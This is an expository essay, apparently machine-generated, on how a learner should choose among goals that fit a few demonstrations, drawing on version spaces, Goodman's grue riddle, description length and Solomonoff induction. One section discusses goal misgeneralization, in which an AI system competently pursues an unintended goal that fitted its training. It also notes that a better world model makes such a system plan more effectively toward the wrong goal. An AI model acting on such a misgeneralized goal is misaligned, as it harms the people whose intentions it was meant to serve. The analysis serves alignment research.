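# Which goal should a learner infer from a handful of demonstrations?

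## Demonstrations, candidate goals and the two ways to be wrong

Learning a goal from demonstrations means working out what someone wants from a few examples of them getting it. Machine learning researchers study this problem under several names. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner observes behaviour and looks for the reward function (a rule that assigns numbers to states or actions) that the demonstrator is trying to maximise. In concept learning, the learner sees examples labelled yes or no and looks for the category that determines the labels.

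A handful of examples fits many goals, and those goals call for different actions once the situation changes. Someone who has fetched three red mugs from a kitchen might want red things, mugs, or anything from the kitchen. A learner that has to act anyway needs a rule for handling this ambiguity. It could pick the goal with the shortest description, the goal that permits the most, or the goal that permits the least. It could also keep every goal that fits.

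### Goals as sets of outcomes

A *demonstration* is an observed case of someone doing what they want done, or an outcome they approve of. A *refusal* is an outcome they turn down. A *candidate goal* is a hypothesis about what the demonstrator wants, treated as a rule that accepts some outcomes and rejects the rest. Its *extension* is the set of outcomes it accepts. A candidate goal *fits the evidence* if it accepts every demonstrated outcome and rejects every refused one.

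Treating demonstrations as labelled examples is a common simplification. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) reduces learning from demonstrations to a series of simpler problems, such as finding a small automaton consistent with a set of example strings. But people make mistakes, and a failed demonstration carries the wrong label. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues allow for this. Their demonstrator succeeds with some probability, and they assume only that she does at least as well as someone acting at random. The example below assumes a demonstrator who makes no mistakes.

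A goal in this sense is a very simple reward function. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define a task as a set of acceptable histories of states and actions, and give a reward of 1 to any history in the set and 0 to any other. One advantage is that such goals are easy to combine, since a history satisfies two tasks at once if it belongs to both sets. Numerical rewards are more fragile. In one of their grid worlds, a reward function learned from demonstrations led an agent to a charging tile without crossing lava, but sent it through the lava when one charging tile was removed.

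The drawback of a yes-or-no goal is that it has no degrees. It cannot express "run as fast as possible", although, according to the same paper, "win the race" produces much the same running if every step carries some risk of losing. It also does not rank failures. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid with a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal" does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that stands at the start forever. Anyone who cares which mistakes do harm has to add that information separately.

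Goals and reward functions also do not correspond one to one. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat reward as a notation for a preference over ways of behaving. Doubling every number in a reward function leaves that preference unchanged, so many reward functions express the same goal. Abel and colleagues also show that some goals have no reward function of the standard kind, which depends only on the current step. For example, an agent might have two states with two actions in each, and a designer who accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any step-by-step reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal makes the fourth optimal too. (If the acceptable policies may differ a little in value, a suitable reward does exist in this case.) These mismatches cause no trouble when the outcome is a single object that the demonstrator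 either wants or does not.

### Sixteen objects and fifteen goals

In a simple example, each object in a house is red or blue, a mug or a bowl, empty or full, and in the kitchen or in the office. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible objects. The learner watches the demonstrator fetch a red, empty mug from the kitchen three times. It also sees her turn down a blue, full bowl in the office.

Suppose each candidate goal is a conjunction, meaning a list of attribute values that an object must have all at once. Each of the four attributes can appear with either of its values or not at all, so there are 3⁴ = 81 lists. Of these, 65 include blue, bowl, full or office, which rules out the object the demonstrator fetched. The other 16 use only that object's values (red, mug, empty and kitchen). One of them is the empty list, which accepts every object, including the bowl she refused, so 15 goals fit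 the demonstrations.

A goal accepts exactly the objects that have every value it requires. Four of the fifteen goals require one value and accept 8 objects each, six require two values and accept 4 each, four require three values and accept 2 each, and one requires all four values and accepts only the demonstrated object. An object that shares *k* values with the demonstrated one is therefore accepted by 2ᵏ − 1 of the fifteen goals.

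| Values shared with the demonstrated object | Number of objects | Example | Goals that accept it, out of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | red, empty mug in the kitchen | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | blue, empty mug in the kitchen | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | blue, empty mug in the office | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | red, full bowl in the office | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | blue, full bowl in the office | 0 |

So all fifteen goals accept one object, all fifteen reject another, and they disagree about the remaining 14. The two objects they agree on are the two the learner has already seen. The second and third demonstrations eliminated no goals because they repeat the first. A learner with a theory of how the demonstrator chooses her examples might still learn something from the repetition, but a learner that only checks which goals fit the demonstrations would not.

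### The version space and its boundaries

*Generalization as Search*, a 1982 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, set out the standard way of organising the goals that fit the evidence. His later textbook chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, presents it again. The *version space* is the set of all candidate goals in the class considered that fit the evidence so far. In the house, it contains fifteen goals.

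Mitchell orders these members from specific to general. One goal is more general than another if it accepts everything the other accepts and something else. For example, "mug" is more general than "red mug". The order is only partial because some goals can't be ranked this way. "Red" and "mug" accept 8 objects each, but neither accepts everything the other does, so neither is more general.

This order gives the version space two boundaries. The *specific boundary* holds the fitting goals for which no more specific goal fits, and the *general boundary* holds those for which no more general goal fits. In the house, the specific boundary is the single goal "red, empty mug in the kitchen", and the general boundary is the four one-value goals "red", "mug", "empty" and "in the kitchen". Mitchell proves that the version space consists of exactly the goals on and between the boundaries, so a learner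 can store only the boundaries. In his example, a learner infers on which days a friend enjoys a water sport. Six weather attributes allow 973 distinct conjunctions, and four labelled days reduce these to six, with one on the specific boundary and two on the general boundary.

New evidence moves the boundaries towards each other. For example, a blue, empty mug in the kitchen rules out about half the version space whether the demonstrator fetches it or refuses to. If she fetches it, every goal that requires red drops out, leaving 7, and the specific boundary moves up to "empty mug in the kitchen". If she refuses, only the 8 goals that require red remain, and the general boundary shrinks to "red".

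All of this depends on the restriction to conjunctions. If any set of objects could be the goal, there would be 2¹⁶ = 65,536 candidates, and the evidence would settle only two objects, leaving 2¹⁴ = 16,384 candidates that fit. For any unseen object, each candidate that accepts it has a counterpart that differs only in rejecting it, so the candidates split evenly, 8,192 to 8,192. Mitchell concludes that a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying any new case. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related point about the choice of attributes.

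The restriction can be wrong. Perhaps the demonstrator wants anything that is red or a mug. That goal fits the evidence, but no conjunction expresses it, so the learner will be wrong whichever of the fifteen it picks. It has no warning of this until the demonstrations rule out every conjunction. If the demonstrator also fetches a red, full bowl and a blue, full mug from the office, for example, the version space becomes empty, and the learner can tell that something was wrong with the class or the labels.

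### When a learner competently pursues the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of an unintended goal that fitted the training situations. The standard example is an agent that learned to run to the place where a coin always lay, rather than to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions: the system could still achieve the intended goal in the new situation, and its behaviour there is consistent with a different goal instead. The first condition rules out incompetence, such as an agent getting stuck when experimenters flip its view of the world upside down. Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly specified reward, where the feedback doesn't match what the designer wants. In the house example, a robot that drops the mug is incompetent. If its owner mistakenly praised it for bringing red bowls,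 the reward was badly specified. If it saw only the correct demonstrations and refusal above, and now skilfully delivers red bowls to someone who wanted mugs, it has misgeneralized. These faults need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) notes that a more accurate model of the world should reduce incompetence but could make a system with the wrong goal worse, because the system would plan more effectively towards that goal.

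A system can perform well in training and still pursue the wrong goal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a short lemma about this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose that the same behaviour is optimal in training under both the intended goal and another goal, and that pursuing the other goal would turn out very badly elsewhere. If the training method may produce any system that performs optimally in training, it may produce one that pursues the other goal. The lemma shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens. It also depends on the training method not favouring any of the systems that do well over the others, and the rules for choosing a goal are meant to make it favour some.

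### Too broad and too narrow

An inferred goal is *too broad* if it includes outcomes the demonstrator would reject, and *too narrow* if it excludes outcomes she would accept. Suppose she wants an empty mug, of any colour and from either room. Four of the sixteen objects meet that description. Here is how some of the fifteen goals compare with that intention.

| Inferred goal | Unwanted objects it accepts | Wanted objects it rejects |
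| --- | --- | --- |
| red, empty mug in the kitchen | 0 | 3 |
| red, empty mug | 0 | 2 |
| mug | 4 | 0 |
| red | 6 | 2 |

A permissive goal can still exclude things the demonstrator wants. "Red", in the last row, is on the general boundary, so it is as permissive as any goal that fits the demonstrations. Yet it is too narrow because it excludes blue mugs, and also too broad because it includes red bowls.

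The two errors also show up in different situations. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a situation non-distinguishing if every optimal way to pursue the wrong goal is also optimal for the true one. Suppose a demonstrator wants any one mug, but the learner has inferred "red mug". If the shelf holds a red mug and a blue mug, the learner takes the red one and the demonstrator is satisfied. The mistake matters only when the red mugs run out. If the learner has instead inferred "red", it may take a red bowl whenever one is on the shelf.

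Counting errors does not settle which goal to infer either. If the demonstrator wanted an empty mug, the most specific goal misjudges 3 objects and "mug" misjudges 4. If the demonstrator wanted any mug, the most specific goal misjudges 7 and "mug" misjudges none. And if all fifteen goals were equally likely to be the intended one, every rule that picks a single goal would be right one time in fifteen. A rule can do better only if people's actual goals tend to be the kind it favours, such as goals with short descriptions or permissive goals, or if the demonstrations carry more information than which goals fit them. Mitchell asks why a learner should prefer the most specific goal to the most general one, and leaves the question open.

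Which rule recovers the intended goal most often? When a rule gets the goal wrong, does the learner leave a wanted mug on the shelf or bring back something that nobody asked for? A rule could recover the intended goal often but lead to the worse of these two errors when it fails.

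## Goodman's grue and the rival goals that fit every demonstration

A person might want any of the goals that fit the evidence in the house, including "red" and "mug". The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a way to construct rivals that nobody would seriously entertain. His method works on any hypothesis and any amount of evidence, and it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with the results. He called this problem the new riddle of induction and illustrated it with the colour of emeralds.

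Suppose that gemologists have only ever found green emeralds. Goodman picks a future time *t* and introduces two words, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) defines in this way:

- An object is *grue* if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.
- An object is *bleen* if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is green.

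The words only sort stones by colour and date of examination together, and no stone changes colour at *t*. Every emerald in the gemologists' notebooks is both green and grue, so the notebooks fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green". The two hypotheses differ on the first emerald examined after *t*, which will be blue if all emeralds are grue.

Finding more green emeralds before *t* does not help rule out the grue hypothesis, because each of them is also grue. Nobody can run the test early either, because any emerald dug up early counts as examined before *t*. A green emerald found after *t* does refute the grue hypothesis, but not similar hypotheses with later dates.

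Rudolf Carnap proposed that only words definable without naming particular times or places support induction, which would rule out "grue", whose definition includes a date, but not "green". Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen". The two languages mirror each other in grammar and meaning, so no test of a word's form can separate the words that support induction from those that don't.

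### The same construction for goals

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), the philosopher David Lewis applies Goodman's riddle to desires, arguing that behaviour alone does not determine what someone wants. A person who seems to want a long life might instead want a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants to live for an even number of weeks. The same argument applies to a learner inferring a goal from demonstrations.

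1. The demonstrations cover a limited range of situations: certain dates, certain places, and a certain amount of power in the hands of whoever acts on the goal.
2. For any intended goal, there is another that accepts the same outcomes inside that range and different ones outside it.
3. A demonstration inside the range fits one of these goals exactly when it fits the other.
4. So if fit is all that counts, no number of demonstrations inside the range favours either goal.

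The first premise is about the evidence and can be false. In a house with sixteen objects and no calendar, for example, the demonstrator could accept or refuse every object. The second premise takes only a little ingenuity to satisfy. Rivals to "mug" include "a mug until 2030 and a bowl after that", "a mug in this house and a bowl in any other", and "a mug, until the learner is strong enough to carry off the whole cupboard". The lemma by Friedl and colleagues about training methods starts from a pair of goals like this, and Goodman's recipe produces such a pair for almost any goal. The third premise follows from how the rivals are built. The conclusion, however, applies only if fit is all that counts. Every selection rule adds some other criterion, and the question is whether that criterion still favors the same goal when the goals are restated in a different vocabulary.

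### Asking the demonstrator

The problem looks easier for goals than for emeralds, because a demonstrator can answer questions about cases that have not come up. The learner can ask today whether she will want mugs in 2031. If she says yes and is right about herself, her answer rules out "a mug until 2030 and a bowl after that". In the house, the learner has seen two of the sixteen objects, so one question about each of the other 14 is enough to determine which of the 16,384 sets that fit the demonstrations the demonstrator wants, even if the learner doesn't restrict goals to conjunctions.

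The advantage shrinks in a larger world. An answer about 2031 rules out only the rivals that differ in that year, so those that first differ in 2032 remain. A general answer, such as "mugs, always", would cover every year, but only if the learner already knows what she means by "mug" and "always". Lewis discusses Saul Kripke's puzzle about this, which uses *quaddition*, an operation that matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever a number exceeds some bound. Even if someone insists that she means addition, a perverse interpreter can read whatever she says, and whatever is written in her brain, as an instruction to quadd.

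She may also have no view about a situation she has never imagined. Asking is still better than waiting, particularly if the learner can work out which cases matter before it reaches them. But asking rules out rival goals one case at a time, and it relies on her and the learner understanding words in the same way, which the riddle puts in doubt.

### What new words do to each rule

Which goal is shortest depends on the words available. If a goal's length is the number of words needed to list its attribute values, "red" has length 1 and "red mug" has length 2. Adding the word "rog" for a red mug reduces the second length to 1. In the last column, the language also has no word for mugs, so speakers have to say "not bowl".

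| Goal | Objects accepted | Words in the original language | Words with "rog" | Words with "rog" and without "mug" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mug | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red mug | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| empty mug | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| red, empty mug | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

As the language changes, "mug" goes from being shorter than "red mug" to tying with it to being longer, even though the sixteen objects and the demonstrator's behaviour stay the same. For every goal, there is a language that expresses it in one word. Similarly, Scorzato (2025) points out in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that a scientist can pack all the assumptions of a theory into one new symbol, Ξ, and write the entire theory as Ξ = 0.

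The weakest-goal rule counts outcomes instead of words, but the count depends on how finely the learner divides the outcomes. (Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist who defends the rule, holds that complexity depends on the vocabulary.) In the original house, "red", "mug", "empty" and "in the kitchen" tie for weakest with 8 objects each. If the learner also notes whether a mug's handle points left or right, each mug counts as two outcomes, so "mug" accepts 16, the other three accept 12, and "mug" is the weakest goal. If the learner instead notes whether each bowl is deep or shallow, "mug" stays at 8 while the others rise to 12 and tie for weakest. However the outcomes are divided, "mug" can never have a smaller count than "red mug", because it accepts everything that "red mug" accepts.

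The narrowest goal depends on which goals the learner allows, although it looks safer because it relies only on comparisons of this kind. A version of grue for the house shows this dependence. Call an object *rue* if it is a red mug or a blue bowl, and *bled* if it is a blue mug or a red bowl. Someone who starts with these words has to define "red" as "rue if it is a mug, and bled if it is a bowl". If candidate goals are conjunctions of rue or bled with shape, fullness and room, 14 goals fit the original evidence instead of 15. Eleven goals are on both lists. "Red" and three others drop out because no conjunction in the new language expresses them, and three odd goals, such as "rue and empty", are added.

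Suppose the demonstrator now also fetches a red, full bowl from the kitchen. In the original language, the narrowest fitting goal is "red, in the kitchen", which accepts 4 objects. In the language with "rue", it is "in the kitchen", which accepts 8, because no other term in that language applies to both objects she fetched. If any set of objects can be a goal, the narrowest is a list of the two she has fetched, and the learner has generalised nothing. A learner that keeps every fitting goal also needs someone to specify which goals are candidates.

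### The invariance theorem and its constant

A standard defence of description length against all this is the *invariance theorem*. It states that, for any two languages that can each express anything a computer can compute, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of any given thing differ by at most a constant, which depends on the languages and not on the thing described. In symbols, |L₁(h) − L₂(h)| ≤ c for every hypothesis h, where L₁(h) and L₂(h) are the lengths of its shortest descriptions in the two languages. The proof uses an interpreter for the second language, written in the first. Putting this interpreter in front of any description in the second language gives a description in the first that is longer only by the interpreter's length. The same argument works in the other direction. In the house example, someone without the word "rog" can define it once and then use it.

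A fixed number of extra bits hardly matters for long descriptions or large amounts of data, but with only a handful of demonstrations it can decide which goal has the shorter description. An interpreter of 100 characters, at eight bits each, makes c equal to 800 bits. A goal that is 1,000 bits shorter than its rival in one language could then be 600 bits longer in the other, since its own description may grow by 800 bits while the rival's shrinks by 800. A goal is certain to remain shorter in the other language only if its lead is more than 2c.

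The theorem does imply that the effect of the language fades with experience. Suppose a learner gives each goal of length L a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, and the weights add up to at most 1. It predicts the demonstrator's next yes or no by a weighted vote of the goals that still fit. Every wrong prediction removes at least half the remaining weight, so the learner makes at most L mistakes, where L is the length of the true goal. Changing the language adds at most c to this limit. An extra 800 mistakes would be tolerable over a million answers, but the learner in the house has seen the demonstrator's verdict on only two objects. Those verdicts also don't change the relative weights of two goals that both fit, which still depend only on the language.

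Muhlstein (2020) proves in *The Relativity of Induction* that, for any finite string of observations and any finite set of describable hypotheses that fit them, one can choose a universal language that gives those hypotheses any desired relative lengths. This follows because any describable way of pairing strings with hypotheses counts as a language, so one can assign the shortest strings to whichever hypotheses one likes. Muhlstein also argues that no universal language is simpler than the rest, because each is the simplest when measured in its own terms, while the others need an interpreter.

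Long-run guarantees have the same gap. *Law without law* (2017) considers a yes-or-no test and a grue-like twin that gives the opposite answer once an observer has made more than a very large number N of observations. The paper's theorem, that a test which has always come out "yes" will probably keep doing so, covers both. It holds only once the number of observations is large enough, so the two tests conflict only if one applies the theorem to small samples. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) still finds the long-run view useful. According to the paper, complexity theory does not solve the riddle but draws attention to how the size of a hypothesis grows with the learning problem, which a fixed translation overhead does not affect. However, a learner with three demonstrations is working at one small size.

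### Entrenchment, natural kinds, natural properties and convexity

Goodman's own solution appeals to the history of words. People have used "green" to make predictions far more often than "grue", which makes "green" better *entrenched*. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better entrenched word overrides the other. Goodman offered this as an account of how people do generalise, and he thought it a mistake to demand a further guarantee that their habits will succeed. But if two conflicting hypotheses are equally well entrenched, Goodman's definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, let neither override the other. This is a problem for inferring goals, because "red" and "mug" are both well entrenched. Entrenchment rules out "rue" but doesn't help the learner tell which of the other two the demonstrator wants.

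W. V. Quine appealed to something older than language, the inborn sense that people and animals have of which things are alike. He suggested that natural selection had shaped this sense to fit the real kinds in nature. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) says that the likeness of green things stands out "because it was useful to our ancestors to recognize green things". But natural selection has also operated only in the past, and before *t*, a creature that expected grue emeralds would have done exactly as well as one that expected green ones.

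This objection seems weaker for goals than for emeralds. A person inferring another person's goal needs a sense of similarity that matches the other person's, not nature's, and people inherit much the same sense. If neither person sees what rue things have in common, "rue" is a poor guess at what the other wants. A machine doesn't inherit this sense. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* raises the problem for deep neural networks, which can be fooled by slightly altered inputs because they respond to features that people cannot understand. Such a network might readily infer a goal that would never occur to its demonstrator.

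Lewis answers that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that naturalness is part of what makes a property the content of a thought or desire. Quadding is "worse by a disjunction" than adding, since it means doing one thing for small numbers and something else for large ones. So a person whose states fit both interpretations intends to add. To intend to quadd, she would have to say or think something that made quadding the better interpretation. Lewis thinks the problem of interpretation has no solution without some such presumption, which he says explicitly is not a psychological discovery about what people happen to want.

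That may be right about what desires are, but it gives the learner little to work with. Lewis gives no way to measure naturalness, and a native speaker of "rue" would presumably say that her own words were the natural ones. People also have many goals with dates and thresholds in them, such as putting the bins out on Tuesdays, or using the good plates unless more than twelve guests are coming. Lewis can allow for such goals, because the presumption in favour of natural goals can yield to evidence. But a demonstrator who has never had more than twelve guests gives no evidence of the exception, so the learner will use the good plates even when thirteen are coming.

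The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors tried to make naturalness testable. He represents qualities as dimensions of a space and requires a natural property to be a *convex* region, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. Green is a band across colour and time. Grue jumps from one band to another at *t*, so it is not convex. In the house example, if an object lies between two others whenever it has every value they share, the convex goals are exactly the conjunctions (apart from the goal that accepts nothing). Convexity therefore yields the class of goals the example began with, but it does not choose among the fifteen that fit.

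However, whether a concept is convex depends on the choice of dimensions. If rue and bled replace red and blue as a dimension, "rue" becomes convex and "red" does not. Scorzato answers that we can't choose the dimensions at will, because only some quantities are directly measurable. A single direct measurement gives a central value and a convex region of error around it, as in 20 ± 1 degrees. Suppose someone measures an emerald's colour at about time *t*, with a clock that is slightly off. The error region is a single box in terms of colour and time, but it splits in two in terms of grue and bleen, because the measurer can't tell whether the measurement came before or after *t*.

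Scorzato accepts that someone could build a detector that measures grue directly, but argues that this would make the grue theory worse. Either the detector reports a larger region of error, and the theory loses accuracy, or it relies on some new measurable quantity, and the theory needs an extra symbol. This breaks the symmetry between green and grue, which the other replies manage only by appealing to history or metaphysics. But Scorzato does not think convexity is enough by itself. It is too strict, since good theories use quantities that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and also too lax, since a crude rule with a long list of exceptions can use convex terms throughout. He proposes going back to length and choosing the shortest formulation among those that are logically equivalent and allow people to measure the same things. For goals, the strictness is the greater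 worry, because a demonstrator may want something that a robot can't measure the way it measures colour and shape, such as a mug that will make a guest feel welcome.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a formal result related to the riddle, the *no-free-lunch theorem* for learning. Under this theorem, all learning rules do equally well on cases they have not seen when their performance is averaged over every possible way of labelling the cases, with equal weight on each.

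The house is a small example of this. Half of the 16,384 sets that fit the evidence include any given one of the 14 unseen objects, and half exclude it, so if all the sets are equally likely, every rule gets 7 of the 14 right on average. A learner that infers "mug" gets all 14 right if the demonstrator wants mugs, but none right if she wants the set that reverses "mug" on every unseen object, which is an extreme grue-like rival. Muhlstein proves a similar result for endless sequences of data. For any observations so far and any describable prediction about the rest, some hypothesis fits the observations and implies the prediction.

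The theorem depends on weighting all goals equally, which is an odd assumption about people. The fifteen conjunctions together get less than a thousandth of the total weight, so a demonstrator drawn at random according to these weights would almost never want "mugs", "anything red", or anything else she could ask for in a few words.

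## Choosing the shortest goal

People can usually state their goals in a few words, so a learner could choose the shortest goal that fits the demonstrations. In the house example, "red", "mug", "empty" and "in the kitchen" tie for shortest because each requires a single value. These are also the weakest goals, so the example doesn't distinguish this rule from the one Bennett defends.

### Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Rissanen

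Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, gave the preference for short hypotheses its most general form. If a general-purpose computer runs a program made of coin flips, any given program of L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so the computer is more likely to print a sequence that has a short program. Solomonoff proposed using these probabilities as a prior, the weights a learner uses before it sees any evidence. The length of the shortest program that prints a sequence is its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of 10,000 bits that repeat 0001, which a one-line program can print. For 10,000 coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the sequence, because it has to spell out every toss.

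Solomonoff's learner keeps every program that agrees with the evidence and predicts by a weighted vote, rather than choosing one hypothesis. If a computable process generates the evidence, the expected squared errors of these predictions add up to at most about 0.35K, even over an endless sequence, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the process. Vitányi and Li (2008) credit this result to Solomonoff in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Favouring short programs only gives them larger starting weights, and guarantees of this kind don't require it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a proof that works for any positive weights. On a logarithmic measure of error, the vote does worse than any single hypothesis in it by at most −log w, where w is that hypothesis's starting weight.

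No computer can run the full method. Sterkenburg adapts an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable predictor eventually succeeds on every computable sequence. An opponent can run the predictor at each step and output a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed a more practical version, the *minimum description length* principle. The learner describes its hypotheses in a restricted language, such as lists of attribute values, where it can compute their lengths. It then looks for the hypothesis that compresses the evidence most.

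### Why a short goal is unlikely to fit by luck

The best-known argument for trusting short hypotheses is that there are few of them. Fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ strings have at most L bits. Suppose a learner sees correct verdicts on m cases drawn at random. A hypothesis that misjudges at least a fraction ε of all cases fits these m with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. So the chance that at least one such hypothesis of at most L bits fits the evidence is less than 2ᴸ⁺¹(1 − ε)ᵐ. *Occam's razor* (Blumer and colleagues, 1987) builds on this reasoning to prove that a learner can learn efficiently if it can quickly find a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits.

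In the house, nine of the 81 conjunctions require at most one value. The chance that one of them fits 20 random verdicts while misjudging a quarter of the objects or more is at most 9 × 0.75²⁰, or about 3%. For all 81 conjunctions, the limit is 26%. With only four verdicts, the limit for the nine short goals is above 100%, so it is no use to the learner.

This calculation doesn't depend on the goals being short. Any nine goals the learner picked in advance would get the same 3%, including nine that require all four values. Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, as Sterkenburg recounts in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023). Shalizi illustrates it in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) with a list of every possible rule, from which the learner may use only those at positions of the form m to the power mᵐ, where m is prime. Most of these rules are enormously long,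 but the guarantee still holds because there are so few of them. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), such results don't imply that anyone should prefer a simple hypothesis to a complex one that fits equally well, which is the choice the learner faces in the house.

The argument also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. So does a newer theorem in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024), which covers the shortest neural network that fits data from a short program. Sterkenburg's second paper, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), uses guarantees like these to derive a reason to trade fit for simplicity, but notes that they may not hold if the source of cases changes. Goal misgeneralization happens in new situations, often after such a change. The better reason to favour short goals is therefore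 the one given at the start of this section, that people tend to have them.

### Two rules called minimum description length

The name "minimum description length" covers two different rules. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) uses it for choosing the shortest hypothesis that fits the data. Grünwald, following Rissanen, uses it for minimising a *two-part code*, L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the data when described using that hypothesis. The two rules can give opposite answers in the house example.

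Suppose the learner writes down a goal by spending one bit on each attribute to record whether the goal mentions it, and another bit on the value if it does. Every goal uses the first four bits, so they drop out of the comparison, leaving a cost of one bit per required value. In general, let this cost be c bits, so that a goal requiring k values costs ck. The goal accepts 2⁴⁻ᵏ objects, so it takes 4 − k bits to say which of them the demonstrator fetched. With n demonstrations, the total is

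ck + n(4 − k).

The refusal serves only to rule out the empty list, with k = 0. For three demonstrations, the costs are as follows.

| Values required | Example | Bits for three demonstrations | Total at c = 1 | Total at c = 3 | Total at c = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | mug | 9 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | red mug | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | red, empty mug | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | red, empty mug in the kitchen | 0 | 4 | 12 | 20 |

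At c = 1, the two-part code selects the narrowest goal, with a total of 4 bits. The one-value goals, which the shortest-fit rule selects, have the longest total, at 10 bits. Each extra required value adds c bits to the goal and saves n bits on the n demonstrations. The two-part code therefore selects the broadest goals when n < c and the narrowest when n > c. The goals in between can at best tie, when n = c.

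The switching point depends on the code, as Goodman's work would suggest. If the learner instead picks each required value from a list of all eight, each value takes 3 bits, and all fifteen goals tie at 12 bits after three demonstrations. Neither code is obviously the right one.

A learner that takes a weighted vote, as Solomonoff's does, faces the same choice about what to count. Suppose c = 1 and the learner must predict whether the demonstrator would accept a blue, empty mug in the kitchen. If the weights reflect only the lengths of the goals, the goals that this mug satisfies hold 58% of the total weight. If the weights also reflect the description length of the three demonstrations under each goal, that share falls to 20%.

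The two rules differ because the two-part code, as used here, also has to account for which object the demonstrator chose. Like the size principle, it assumes that she picks at random from everything she would accept. Under that assumption, someone who wanted any mug would be unlikely to fetch the same one three times. But she may have fetched it each time because it was the nearest. Vitányi and Li describe a similar failure in which a fair coin happens to land the same way every time, and their ideal form of minimum description length infers that the coin always lands that way.

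If the learner takes the objects as given and encodes only the verdicts, any goal that fits determines the verdicts with no further bits, so the two-part code reduces to the shortest-fit rule. Vitányi and Li think this is reasonable when someone else has fixed the cases and the learner only has to predict labels, but absurd when the learner sees only positive examples. A learner inferring English grammar from the *Oxford English Dictionary* would conclude that any string of letters is English, since that grammar is very short and has no exceptions in the dictionary. The house example avoids this result only because the demonstrator turned down a bowl, which gave the learner a negative example.

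The rules also handle a demonstrator's mistakes differently. The two-part code can treat a few verdicts as errors if listing them adds less length than switching to a longer goal that fits them, while the shortest-fit rule has to reproduce every error. Manoj and Srebro prove that if a random 10% of labels are wrong, the shortest program that fits them all ends up mispredicting 18% of new labels, however much data it gets, whereas the best predictor mispredicts only 10%. This happens because the shortest way to reproduce the errors is a formula that flips some verdicts in a random-looking pattern, and the formula flips some new verdicts too.

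### Experiments with logical rules

Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, tested how much it matters to count the examples. They compared minimum message length, a close relative of minimum description length that uses explicit priors, with an earlier description-length score. The earlier score adds the number of terms in a rule to the number of examples it gets wrong. With positive examples only, the rule that accepts everything does best on that score, because it is as short as possible and makes no errors. The new score adds a penalty for specifying which of the accepted cases were given as examples, and this penalty is largest for a rule that accepts everything.

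A second feature of the new score has the opposite effect, because it assigns fewer bits to general terms. In a small example about the numbers 0 to 9, "prime" takes 2 bits, while "even" takes fewer because it applies to more of the numbers.

The main experiments covered 30 tasks from domains such as the rule-guessing game Zendo and one-dimensional grid puzzles. For each task, the researchers generated 10,000 random logic programs and picked the best one according to each score, so neither score benefited from a better search method. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to positive and negative test cases.

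The two scores did about equally well on the standard tasks, and also when the researchers randomised 10% to 50% of the labels. The new score did better when examples were few or one-sided. It had a significant advantage in 11 of 12 tests that varied the proportion of positive examples, and at all eight training sizes from 1 to 500. The largest gain, 6.8 percentage points, came with a single example. In another test, using a learner that searched for good rules instead of sampling them, the gain was 9.2 points with only positive examples and 25.9 with only negative examples.

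Giving general terms shorter codes added 6.6 points with a single example, but no significant amount with more. In the two-part calculation, broad goals similarly do best at first, but their advantage shrinks as demonstrations accumulate.

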